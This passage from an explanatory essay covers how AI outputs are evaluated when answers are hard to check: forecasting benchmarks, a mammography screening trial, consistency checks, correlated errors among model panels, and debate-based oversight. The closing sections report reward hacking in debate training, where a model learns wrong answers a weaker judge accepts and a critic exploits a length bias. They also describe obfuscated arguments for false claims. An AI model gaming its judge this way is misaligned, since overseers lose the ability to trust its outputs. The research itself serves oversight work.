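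The AI model also starts each forecast from the physical system's analysis. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that a new version of the physical system, prepared for 2026, made the AI forecasts worse, so developers had to retrain the AI model on data from the new version. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, describes the AI model's second version, which adds ocean waves and more land-surface variables.

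### Record-breaking extremes

A model trained on past weather might do badly at forecasting record-breaking weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported that this happens in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026). They collected 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records from 2020, counting each grid cell separately. ECMWF's high-resolution physical model beat three leading AI models on all three kinds of record at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

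Six months later, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when they compared ensembles using 2022 data in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen had Brier scores for record heat that were 24% and 21% better, respectively, than the physical ensemble's. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen.

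Most of the disagreement probably comes from the type of forecast. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested each give a single number. One of them, GraphCast, was trained to minimise squared error, which favours the average of the possibilities. If tomorrow will be either 32°C or 40°C, with equal chances, and the record is 38°C, the average is 36°C, so GraphCast doesn't forecast a record even though there is an even chance of one. The other two models were trained to minimise absolute error, which favours the median, so they should forecast a record only when one is at least as likely as not. The physical model produces one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes forecast 40°C.

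Scoring only the days on which records were broken adds to this advantage. A forecaster who predicted a record every day would look excellent on those days, a problem that statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*. To address this, Zhang and colleagues also scored the cases where a model had forecast a record, and the physical model still scored better. But this second test compares two different types of forecast.

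*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same three AI models over the same year. The researchers converted each single-number forecast into probabilities, based on the weather that had followed similar forecasts. For example, if records were broken on half of the days with a forecast of 36°C, that forecast became a 50% chance of a record. After this conversion, the AI models were the most informative in most settings, even for record-breaking weather. However, the researchers fitted the conversion to the same data they scored, so their result shows how much information the forecasts contained, which may be more than a forecaster could have extracted in 2020.

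Even record heat is hard to observe. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of 2022, one with 795,818 heat records and the other with 622,799. Only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI ensembles clearly led when scored against the first reconstruction. Against the second, the results were mixed, and the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight Greenwich time three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues then scored the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, and the AI ensembles led again, by 7% to 19% on records. That seems enough to me to prefer the AI ensembles for heat, although it is one year of one variable and doesn't cover their weakness on cyclones.

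### Forecasting world events

There are fewer questions about elections, wars and prices than about temperatures, and they are less alike. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of forecasting such events. Its "dataset" questions come from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and its "market" questions from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or publish forecasts.

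In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The gap on market questions was still wide in April 2026, at 0.059 against 0.039, based on figures in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on those questions.

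The superforecasters still ranked first overall on 6 July, with 69.3 on ForecastBench's index. Lightning Rod, a company that builds forecasting systems, reported 67.7 for one of its systems. According to *Epoch AI*, the index adjusts for question difficulty and runs from 0 to 100, where 50 is an uninformed guess. The two scores correspond to Brier scores of very roughly 0.094 and 0.104.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for the difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values for the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these results proves equality, because a small sample can fail to reveal a real difference.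 The superforecasters' record covers 521 resolved dataset questions but only 57 market questions, and each group counts for half of the overall score.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises some good objections, although the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the dispute. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison with current systems relies on a statistical adjustment. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are normally a large part of their method.

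A system that copies the prices of a good market will also get a good Brier score without forecasting anything, and comparing its answers with the outcomes won't show that it copied. When GPT-4.5 was given the market prices for a set of questions, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A tester can withhold the prices, or count only a system's improvement on them.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by giving professional forecasters and AI systems the same new questions each season. It compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

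score = 100 · ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability)

In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team averaged −20.03, which means it typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the latest season, a difference of about 0.3% (p = 0.935). The spring average, over 99 shared questions, was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in the summer. The best systems are therefore about as good as the best people at these questions, but not yet superhuman.

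Many questions that governments care about have no observable answer. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of whether cutting police funding would raise crime. A government will either cut the funding or leave it alone, so nobody can observe both outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI systems on a strategy game, Freeciv, where it can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. A good record in the game would be encouraging, but the real world may be harder in ways the game leaves out.

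### A screening trial judged by later cancers

The Swedish MASAI trial judged AI-supported breast screening by counting the cancers that appeared after a screening had missed them, whereas tests of medical programs often measure how well they agree with doctors. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial's researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. After exclusions, 53,043 women were in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

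In the control group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the AI group, a program decided whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them detect cancers. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that this reduced the reading work by 44%.

The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if there is no next one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). They had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just below that threshold. The trial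 did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers diagnosed by the end of the follow-up, against 73.8% without it. *Specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. These percentages imply that the AI group had about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers, while the control group had about 262 and 93.

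AI support found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance could account for part of the mismatch. Some of the extra cancers would probably have gone undetected until the next screening, and finding them earlier may still have helped. Others may never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish these cases. The trial tested radiologists working with a program, so it doesn't show how well the program would do alone.

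### When nobody follows up

The MASAI trial followed the women regardless of what the radiologists had decided. Without such follow-up, a program that finds disease early can look worse than doctors even when it outperforms them.

Suppose radiologists and a program read the same 10,000 scans. Both find the same 60 cancers, which biopsies confirm. The program also flags 100 scans that the radiologists consider clear. If the hospital trusts the radiologists, it sends these women home, and a tester records 100 false alarms. But suppose 30 of the women develop cancer within two years at the place the program marked, and nobody else does.

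| | Program | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Without follow-up | finds 60 of 60 cancers, 100 false alarms | find 60 of 60 cancers, no false alarms |
| With follow-up | finds 90 of 90 cancers, 70 false alarms | find 60 of 90 cancers, no false alarms |

The radiologists' record looks perfect until someone checks what happened to the women. Manheim thinks this check is unlikely. Doctors who diagnose one of these cancers a year later have no reason to look up a flag that their colleagues overruled, and the hospital may not have kept it.

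To avoid the trap, a hospital has to store every flag when the program makes it and later match all patients, flagged or not, against a cancer register. Even a trial like MASAI would count a cancer against the AI group if the program had marked it and a radiologist had dismissed the mark, and only the stored flags would show whether the program or the radiologist was wrong.

Follow-up also becomes harder once doctors take the program seriously. They can't ethically leave 100 flagged women untested for two years to find out whether the flags were right. They can get an answer sooner by ordering more scans or biopsies immediately, but a biopsy can't show whether a cancer it finds would ever have made the woman ill.

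### Rare errors and driverless cars

When errors are rare, a checker needs a very large number of cases to compare two systems. Suppose one system has an error rate of p₁ and another of p₂, and each handles its own n cases. The usual standard is 5% significance and 80% power. A test then has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of finding the real one. The number of cases for each system is about

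n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For error rates of 50% and 40%, the formula gives fewer than 400 cases. For 0.5% and 0.4%, it gives about 70,000, although the better system makes a fifth fewer errors in both cases. To confirm a difference as small as the one MASAI found in interval cancers, a trial would need almost 590,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had.

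Checkers can save a lot of work by giving both systems the same cases, because only the cases where one is right and the other is wrong affect the comparison. If both systems err on 0.35% of cases, only the worse one errs on another 0.15%, and only the better one errs on another 0.05%, about 16,000 cases are enough to tell which is better. This method works for reading scans but not for driving, because two drivers can't make the same journey in the same traffic.

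Driverless cars show how long it can take to collect enough outcomes. In the United States, road crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven. If the rate were exactly one, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of going 300 million miles without a death, since e^−3 is about 0.05. A fleet would therefore have to drive that far without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was safer than people. If it were 20% safer and some deaths occurred, confirming the difference at the usual standard would take about 18 billion miles.

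Researchers can get an answer much sooner from less serious crashes. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, a company whose cars had 80% fewer could demonstrate an advantage in about 9 million miles. A company whose cars had 20% fewer would need about 184 million. So a company can have strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people but little direct evidence about deaths. Fewer injuries need not mean fewer deaths, because software may be bad at handling the rare situations that kill people.

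The result also depends on which human drivers are in the comparison. The average for all drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, so a self-driving fleet could beat it and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver. To be superhuman, the fleet would have to beat the best drivers, but no individual drives far enough in a lifetime to have a measurable death rate. Insurers could pool the records of careful drivers, but that would give the group's average rather than show how safe the best drivers are.

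The miles have to be comparable as well. A fleet that drives mostly in sunny cities at moderate speeds should have fewer deaths per mile than the national average, which includes icy roads and fast rural highways. People often don't report minor collisions, so a company that reports every scrape can look worse than it is. New cars also protect their passengers better than old ones, whoever is driving.

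Manheim adds that crash counts probably can't show whether a car avoids accidents caused by other drivers or just causes none itself. If another driver runs a red light and a driverless car brakes in time, there is no crash to count. An investigator could look for such near misses in the car's recordings, but would have to judge what a human driver would have done.

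## Checking answers against one another

Many answers come without a certificate, and no later event will show whether they were right. Software testers have long faced this problem. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that testers usually compare a program's output with the correct one, so they need an *oracle*, some way of finding out what the correct output is. Often nobody has one, because people tend to write programs for calculations they can't do themselves.

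A tester who can't check a program's answer directly can still compare its answers with one another. Suppose a program finds the length of the shortest route between two towns on a map of 50,000 two-way roads. The tester may not know whether 412 kilometres is right, but the shortest route back must be equally long, and adding a road to the map can't make the shortest route longer. If the program gives 412 kilometres one way and 409 the other, at least one answer is wrong. Tsong Yueh Chen and two colleagues named this method *metamorphic testing* in 1998. The tester changes the input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, runs the program again and compares the results.

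### Consistency checks in chess

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to AI systems whose answers people can't grade. A *consistency check* tests whether a system's answers obey a rule that any correct set of answers would obey. With f for the system, P for a relation between the questions x₁, x₂, … and Q for the relation that must then hold between the correct answers, the system is consistent if

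P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

For example, x₁ might ask for the chance that Argentina wins the World Cup, and x₂ for the chance that it survives the group stage. P is the fact that a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, and Q requires the second probability to be at least as high as the first. A system that answers 50% and 40% has made a mistake, but the check can't show which answer is wrong.

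Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program that plays far better than any person. It scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They used four rules:

- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the score.
- Playing the program's own recommended move should not change the score much, because the score already assumes best play.
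- Giving White's position to Black and Black's to White should not change the score of the player to move.
- If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the score.

For the first three rules, they took 400,000 positions from master games, and for the last they generated 200,000 positions at random. The table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

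| Rule | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Swapping the players' positions | 0.4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

A difference of 0.5 equals the gap between a certain draw and a 50% chance of winning with a 50% chance of drawing. The last row looks worse partly because the researchers compared several versions of each board and recorded the largest difference.

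In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. Once the move was on the board, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Even a beginner who would lose every game to Leela could see that the two estimates are inconsistent.

Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before giving a score reduced the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, which is less than one might expect. The researchers also found severe failures more efficiently with a *genetic algorithm*. They started with 1,000 random positions, kept those whose scores changed most when they turned the board around, swapped pieces between them, made small random changes, and repeated this for up to 20 generations. Score differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions this search examined, compared with 0.05%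 of random ones.

A random test that finds no failures can therefore be misleading. In 400,000 attempts, swapping the players' positions never changed Leela's score by more than 0.75. By the same reasoning as for a driverless fleet without a fatal crash, the true rate of larger changes is probably below 1 in 130,000 for positions like those tested. That figure doesn't apply to positions an opponent deliberately searched for.

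### Checks on forecasts

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and gives 0.5 to the event not happening. Its estimates add up to 1.1, but the correct probabilities must add up to 1. Whatever the correct probabilities are, the model's two errors add up to at least 0.1, so at least one estimate is off by 0.05 or more. The closest pair that adds up to 1 is 0.55 and 0.45.

If a model gives a probability of 0.6 that an event will happen and 0.5 that it won't, someone betting at those odds would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it happens and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They would lose 10 cents either way. Changing the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the model's total squared error from 0.41 to 0.405 if the event happens and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't. The improvement is tiny because most of the error in a forecast usually comes from not knowing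 what will happen, which making the probabilities consistent doesn't change.

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants. Besides the rule for an event and its negation, they checked that rewording a question didn't change the answer, and that forecasts for successive years moved in a possible direction. The forecast 100-metre world record, for instance, can't get slower between 2028 and 2032. The last check used *Bayes' rule*, by which there are two ways to calculate the chance that A and B both happen:

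P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Successive years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 improved greatly on every check except Bayes' rule, and the researchers took this as a sign that more complex checks may keep exposing errors as models improve. Part of the contrast comes from the scoring, because they scored Bayes' rule by the square root of the difference between its two sides. A difference of 0.04 therefore counts as a strong violation, whereas the probabilities of an event and its negation must miss a total of 1 by 0.2.

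Random variation doesn't explain most of the failures. When the researchers asked exactly the same question four times, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations as when they reworded it. The rewordings were mostly sound, though one question about a fall used "by 2035" in one version and "before 2035" in the other. A forecaster could reasonably answer those two versions slightly differently, but not 20 points apart.

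The researchers then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 19 of 175 pairs to 5. Strong violations rose from 13 of 104 to 18 on reworded questions, and from 30 of 51 to 35 on Bayes' rule. These increases are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that fixing one kind of inconsistency fixed the others.

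### Checks on legal judgments

Courts disagree about hard cases, so legal decisions often have no agreed correct answer to check against. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They then made ten altered versions of each record, some with more or worse crimes and some with fewer or milder ones. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. A checker can see that these decisions are inconsistent without knowing who deserves bail.

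They also tested a smaller language model that other researchers had designed to predict whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact changed the verdict only when the model was already close to undecided, so testing random facts alone would have made the model look quite stable. But when they used the model's internal workings to find the fact it weighted most heavily and reworded that one, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped.

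### Newer checks and newer models

Forecasts can pass simple checks and fail harder ones. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a rule that connects four of them:

P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B)

Suppose a model gives event A a probability of 0.5, event B 0.4, both together 0.3, and at least one of them 0.8. It correctly treats "both" as less likely than either event and "at least one" as more likely. But the probabilities of A and B should add up to the same total as those of "both" and "at least one", and here the totals are 0.9 and 1.1. With a gap of 0.2, at least one of the four forecasts must be off by 0.05 or more.

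The simplest check is to ask the same question again, and recent models still fail it on tasks that call for judgement. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI-written reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of the papers. This is a strict standard, since a model with a 94.4% chance of giving a paper its usual score on each attempt would give ten identical scores only about 56% of the time. Even so, a paper near the borderline could be accepted or rejected by luck.

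*Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, found that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise the scores that AI reviewers gave it. Better writing may deserve a somewhat better score, so the rule that rewording shouldn't change a score is weaker than the rules for chess. But an author can deliberately use rewording to raise a paper's score, much as the genetic algorithm exploited Leela.

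### What a pass is worth

A model that gives every event a probability of 0.5 passes the check on negation, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. It also passes the checks on rewording, Bayes' rule and the four connected forecasts, even though its answers contain no information about the world. A tester could catch it by asking for each team's chance of winning when exactly one of three teams must win, because its answers would add up to 1.5 instead of 1. But forecasts based on a detailed and completely false account of the world could pass that check too.

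A chess program that scores every position as a draw satisfies all four consistency rules that Leela sometimes breaks, but it would choose moves no better than chance. Consistency is therefore a poor way to rank systems by skill.

If the rule behind a check is sound, a system that fails the check has given at least one wrong answer. Fluri and colleagues argue that a system with such failures can't be trusted in high-stakes decisions. That is fair for GPT-3.5-turbo, which contradicted itself on half of the negated questions. For a system like Leela, the failure rate matters more than the fact that it sometimes fails. A player would still do better to follow Leela than a grandmaster, and could catch some of Leela's blunders by comparing its scores before and after the move.

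Passing the checks is stronger evidence that an answer is right when the checks catch more of the wrong answers. Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 answers are wrong, and the checks flag 30 of those and none of the right ones. An answer that passes then has a 7.2% chance of being wrong (70 out of 970), down from 10%. If the developer then trains the system until all its answers pass these checks, but it gets no more of them right, the chance goes back to 10%. Testers therefore need some checks that developers haven't used in training.

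### Agreement among several judges

Another way to check an answer is to put the question to several systems. In the earlier example, five people were each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their majority was right 94% of the time, assuming their errors were independent. If five such judges share all their errors, their majority is right only 80% of the time, no better than one judge alone. Real panels fall in between. The middle row of the table assumes that the judges all give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest.

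| The five judges | Majority is right | Unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always independent | 94% | 99.9% |
| Share an answer on half of the questions | 87% | 85% |
| Always share an answer | 80% | 80% |

In the middle case, the majority is right 91% of the time when the five judges split, and less often when they all agree. A split shows that the judges reached their answers independently, which may not be true when they are unanimous.

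Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used one set of 71 models and another of 349, each with more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the two models agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. In the second, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

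Two models in the first set, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, so a user who consulted both would in effect have consulted one model twice. Neither company had publicly described a connection.

Errors in the answer key probably inflate these figures. Suppose a model scores 88% on a test where 5% of the recorded answers are wrong. Up to five of the twelve points it loses may be for right answers, and other good models will lose the same points. As models improve, these false errors make up a larger share of the answers marked wrong, so better models would seem to share more errors even if their real mistakes were independent. The same doubt applies to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which found 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed. On one of them, every model chose the same option, which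 the key marks as wrong. The models may share a misconception, but the recorded answer is also worth checking.

Majority voting can do worse than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models made their errors independently and each was right only 75% of the time, their majority vote would be right on about 98% of yes-or-no questions.

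At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper is too generous in taking this to mean that the models collectively knew the answers. If the questions had four options, fifteen models guessing at random would have produced at least one right answer on 98.7% of them.

### Difficult questions and shared mistakes

Models can fail together just because some questions are hard for all of them. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) analysed 27,842 test items and found a median agreement between models of 0.498, where 0 is the level expected by chance. After a statistical adjustment for item difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. Zinner concludes that high agreement alone is not evidence of a hidden common cause. This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, because they looked at which wrong answer the models chose, while Zinner's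 adjustment concerns whether the models were wrong on the same items.

Questions that are hard for every judge, though, damage a vote as much as any other cause of shared errors. Suppose five judges are always right on three-quarters of yes-or-no questions. On the tricky remainder, each has only a 20% chance of being right, and their errors on any given question are independent. Each judge is right 80% of the time overall. The majority is nearly always wrong on the tricky questions, so it is right only 76% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

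Zinner also found that models from the same developer were barely more likely to fail together than models from different developers, so the number of developers represented on a panel is a poor guide to how independent its members are. Joint failure rose by a factor of 4.3 when the researchers gave the models severely conflicting instructions.

### Nine adjudicators and a rejected paper

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, Wei, et al., 2026) tested whether AI reviewers correct one another as members of a scientific committee are supposed to. The researchers had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as a second human's did. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times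 as correlated as the humans' errors. Their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.

A standard formula shows how correlation shrinks a panel. If k judges are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average score is as accurate as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With eight judges, a correlation of 1/4 gives 2.9 and a correlation of 1/3 gives 2.4. Adding more judges soon stops helping, because with a correlation of 1/4 even an unlimited number of them are worth only four.

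The researchers also asked nine AI adjudicators to accept or reject papers based on their reviews. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a paper that a conference had rejected. All nine adjudicators recommended accepting it after reading AI-written reviews, but a majority recommended rejecting it after reading the original human reviews. Across the study, all nine went against the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers with AI reviews and 5.8% with human ones.

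The conference's decision serves as the answer key, but it may have been wrong. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But the adjudicators still failed a consistency check, voting unanimously to accept the paper in one case and by majority to reject the same paper in the other. If the paper had one right verdict, one of those decisions was wrong. Using nine votes did not protect against omissions in the reviews.

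Mueller and the other researchers tried six remedies, including a more varied choice of models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to those of human reviewers. Agreement after such an exchange is therefore weaker evidence than agreement before it. Someone who relies on a panel should collect every answer before the models see one another's, and spend the available human time on the questions where they disagree. If such a question has only one right answer, at least one of the models must be wrong.

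## Judging with help from other AI systems

If none of the judges on a panel notices a flaw, their vote won't catch it. AI systems can also help by pointing out flaws and arguing about them before a judge, often a person, who is less capable than the system being examined. Researchers call such methods *scalable oversight* because they hope that better systems will give better help, so that supervision can keep up as systems improve.

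### Testing the methods on questions with known answers

To find out whether help improves a judge's verdicts, experimenters need questions that they can answer and the judge can't. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra named this approach *sandwiching* in 2021, because the system sits between non-experts who need its help and experts who can tell whether the help worked. The judge answers alone and then with help, and the experimenters measure how much closer the help brings the judge's answers to the experts'. If non-experts are right 60% of the time alone and 75% with help, and experts are right 90% of the time, the help closed half the gap.

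A judge can improve by copying a good system without supervising it. Samuel Bowman and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by letting people answer hard questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. Together they did better than either did alone, so the people must have rejected some of the model's mistakes. Many later experiments include a condition called *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer that the experimenters assign. If the assigned answer is wrong half the time, a judge who always believes the model scores 50%.

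Success in these tests may not carry over to questions that nobody can answer. Burden calls this a problem of *external validity*, the extent to which a result holds outside the setting of the study. People have already solved the questions with known answers, so a person can probably follow the arguments for those answers. Many experiments also create the gap between judge and system by hiding a text from the judge. A helper can close that gap by quoting the right sentence, but quotations can't make up for a lack of ability. Experimenters with an answer key also notice when help makes judges confidently wrong, and change the method. Without a key, they would see only that the judges had become more confident.

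### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. The systems take turns, each can attack what the other has said, and the judge picks a winner. Developers would train the systems to win. The researchers borrowed from interactive proofs and assumed that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. In a small demonstration, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% when two debaters chose them.

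Experiments in 2024 had mixed results. Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and that of weaker language models from 48% to 76%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested debate on mathematics, code and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered directly. Some of the earlier improvement probably came from debaters quoting the hidden story.

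In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used topics few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Then one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three turns of up to 100 words.

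| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate clearly helped people correct false beliefs, but their accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin between two statements. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, 53 of whom ended up right, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that rise has a p-value of 1.0, so it is no evidence of a real improvement.

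*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation of why debate helped GPT-5.2 and apparently harmed Claude Sonnet 4. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, a second instance of that model (the critic) agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model (the judge) decided whether the solution was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference for the other two pairs, in which the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both problems before relying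 on debate.

A debater's style can also sway the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: jargon, padding, a logical fallacy, or an early claim that framed everything after it. Judgments moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. No single trick had a significant effect on its own.

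Liu and colleagues kept only speeches that had swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none of them the other way, so jargon may matter less in an ordinary debate. This doesn't reassure me much, because a developer who trains debaters to win also selects speeches that sway judges, and does so over many more rounds.

An honest debater may also be unable to expose a lie. Suppose a system defends a false claim with an argument of 200 steps, all of which look sound. Its opponent can recognize that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step, and the system that wrote the argument may not be able to find it either. The judge sees a detailed case and an opponent with no specific objection. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate in which the opponent states how likely each step is to be true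 and doesn't have to find the error. It has theoretical guarantees, under assumptions that real systems may not meet.

### Training a model through debate

Most of these experiments used models without training them further, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used reinforcement learning to teach it to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each problem. If six votes favored the solution, for example, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

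The researchers had the correct answers but hid them from the judge. For comparison, they trained another copy directly on those answers.

| What the model was rewarded for | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Convincing the judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Convincing the judge against a critic | 74.7% |
| Giving the correct answer | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the difference between the top and bottom rows, which is only about two points. Its effect later in training matters more. Without a critic, the model found kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell (*reward hacking*). With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Developers working on problems without an answer key couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they would need a method in which accuracy doesn't collapse if they train for too long.

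The method worked only after the researchers limited the critic's speeches to 150 words or fewer. In earlier trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably exploit such biases by default. Even without an answer key, anyone would notice a critic that always wins, but one that wins slightly too often would be much harder to spot. A word limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error.

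### Critiques and checkable solutions

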